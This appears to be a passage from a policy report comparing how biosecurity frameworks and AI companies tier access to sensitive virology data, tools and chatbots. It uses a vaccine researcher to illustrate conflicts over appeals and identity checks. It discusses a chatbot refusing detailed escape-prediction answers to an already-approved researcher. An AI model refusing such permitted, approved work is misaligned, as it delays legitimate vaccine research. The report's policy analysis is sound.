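| Framework and what it controls | Tier for this request | What the university virologist gets | Who decides, and on what evidence | Appeal | Researcher without an institution | Legal force | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Data Levels (new data) | BDL-3 or BDL-4 | Analysis inside a trusted research environment | Approver not stated; identity, project and signed agreement | Neutral arbiter | Not stated | None; needs a law or funders' rules | None reported |
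| NTI framework (tools) | Level 3 or 4 | API access, or the full model after stricter checks | Developer or platform; identity, scientific record and, for the full level 4 model, project plans | Not stated | API likely; full level 4 model difficult | None; voluntary | CEPI is designing a similar system |
| *Know Your Scientist* (users of hosted tools) | All three tiers apply together | Use of the tool, with screening and monitoring | University vouches and host decides; role, purpose and exclusion lists | Left to each host | Needs a sponsor | None; hosts could write it into their terms | None reported |
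| BioTIER (chatbot answers) | Depends on the question | General biology and some laboratory methods, but no detailed escape predictions | Decision-maker not stated; verified status and institutional oversight | Not stated | General biology only | None; a recommendation | Used to test models, not to verify users |
| OpenAI (its own models) | Trusted Access or GPT-Rosalind | Help with approved biology work; position on escape predictions not stated | OpenAI; organisation, purpose and internal controls | Not stated | Only through an organisation or team | Contract | In use |
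| Anthropic (its own models) | Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 with looser biology safeguards | Anthropic; criteria not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Company terms | In use |
| CEPI's Engine (data and tools) | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not settled; CEPI plans objective criteria | Not stated | Intended to include responsible users anywhere | Contracts planned | In development |

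The word "tier" means something different in almost every row. It can mean a class of data, the risk level of a tool, a layer of checking, a set of questions or, for OpenAI, an access programme. If a university told a scientist that she was "cleared for tier 3", she might expect BDL-3 data or a medium-risk tool, but in *Know Your Scientist*, tier III is the monitoring applied to every user.

### Agreement and conflict

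Under all the frameworks, most biology should stay open. Both researchers could freely use BDL-0 data and level 1 tools, and ask a chatbot about immunology. Checks should also become stricter as the risk rises, although the frameworks measure risk differently. Nearly all of them count vaccine research as a legitimate purpose.

The frameworks conflict most sharply over the virologist's central question. She could get permission to study the antibody measurements and run the prediction tool, yet a chatbot that followed BioTIER would refuse to discuss the detailed results. A strict default makes sense for a service with millions of anonymous users, but it is harder to justify for someone a data host has already approved for this project. Developers could resolve the conflict by moving some escape predictions into BioTIER's middle set and opening them only to projects with such approval.

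The frameworks also disagree about who should judge the applicant. Under NTI's framework, the host examines the applicant's evidence itself, so a good publication record can partly make up for the lack of an employer. *Know Your Scientist* relies on an institution that knows the applicant. That should catch more false claims about a project, but the independent researcher then needs someone else who is willing to take responsibility for him.

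The frameworks are weakest on appeals. A mistaken refusal could delay a vaccine update, and only Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent remedy. The non-profit IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply, which shows that a smaller improvement is practical.

### Using the frameworks together

Each framework controls something different, so none can replace the others. Restricting the measurements would not stop someone from using a tool already trained on similar data, and a chatbot's refusal would not stop that tool from working.

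But the data and tool proposals do not yet fit together well. The virologist's measurements have to stay in the trusted research environment, while NTI's framework favours keeping a risky tool on its developer's server, behind an API. She therefore has to run the tool inside the research environment. For that she needs the full model, so she has to pass the strictest check that NTI proposes for the tool's level. The licence would also forbid her to share the model, so the developer would have to make an exception for the copy in the research environment.

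If she then trained the tool further on the measurements, the new weights might have to stay there too. She could not paste the measurements into an outside chatbot either, because someone would have to check any results before they left. The independent researcher would have a bigger problem, because he would have API access but no copy of the model. He might have permission to use both the data and the tool but no way to use them together.

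The simplest solution is to put the data, the tools and a chatbot in the same secure place. CEPI's Engine could do some of this by letting AI agents work with data that stay with their owners. Operators of trusted research environments could also license prediction tools and install them for all approved users, so scientists would not each need their own copy.

A common identity check would save time as well. As things stand, the virologist would have to prove her identity to a data host, a tool host and at least one AI company, and her university might have to support every application. The hosts could share proof of her identity and employment but still judge her project separately, so that one host's mistaken refusal wouldn't shut her out everywhere.

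### Capable agents and unsafe laboratories

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned that general-purpose AI agents may become able to do some of what restricted biological tools do, which could weaken safeguards that rely mainly on limiting access to particular tools or datasets.

Accidents can happen even when every user is honest. In August, the research organisation GovAI argued that policymakers had concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidents and errors. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as more frequent than misuse but usually less serious. AI could increase the number of accidents by helping more people attempt advanced experiments.

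GovAI is particularly concerned about a "gray zone" of poorly equipped laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who work with dangerous materials outside or at the edges of normal safety systems. Most of them mean no harm, so a check for bad intentions would let them through, and might even reassure a host that had never asked how they handle a virus.

Some frameworks do cover biosafety. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts look for a biosafety committee, and OpenAI considers biosafety controls for its Special Access Program. GovAI would go further and make biosafety certification, or a similar assurance, a condition of access to AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological abilities. It also wants a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, so laboratories can learn from one another's mistakes.

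Certification would make little difference to the two researchers until someone tested their predictions with live virus. The university virologist could then turn to her institution's biosafety office, but the independent researcher would need a partner laboratory, perhaps one without the money for better equipment or training. A strict rule could prevent an accident there, but unless funders helped the laboratory meet the standard, it could also stop the region from doing its own vaccine research. With that help, a small laboratory could use a certificate to prove to a foreign host that it works safely, even if the host had never heard of it.
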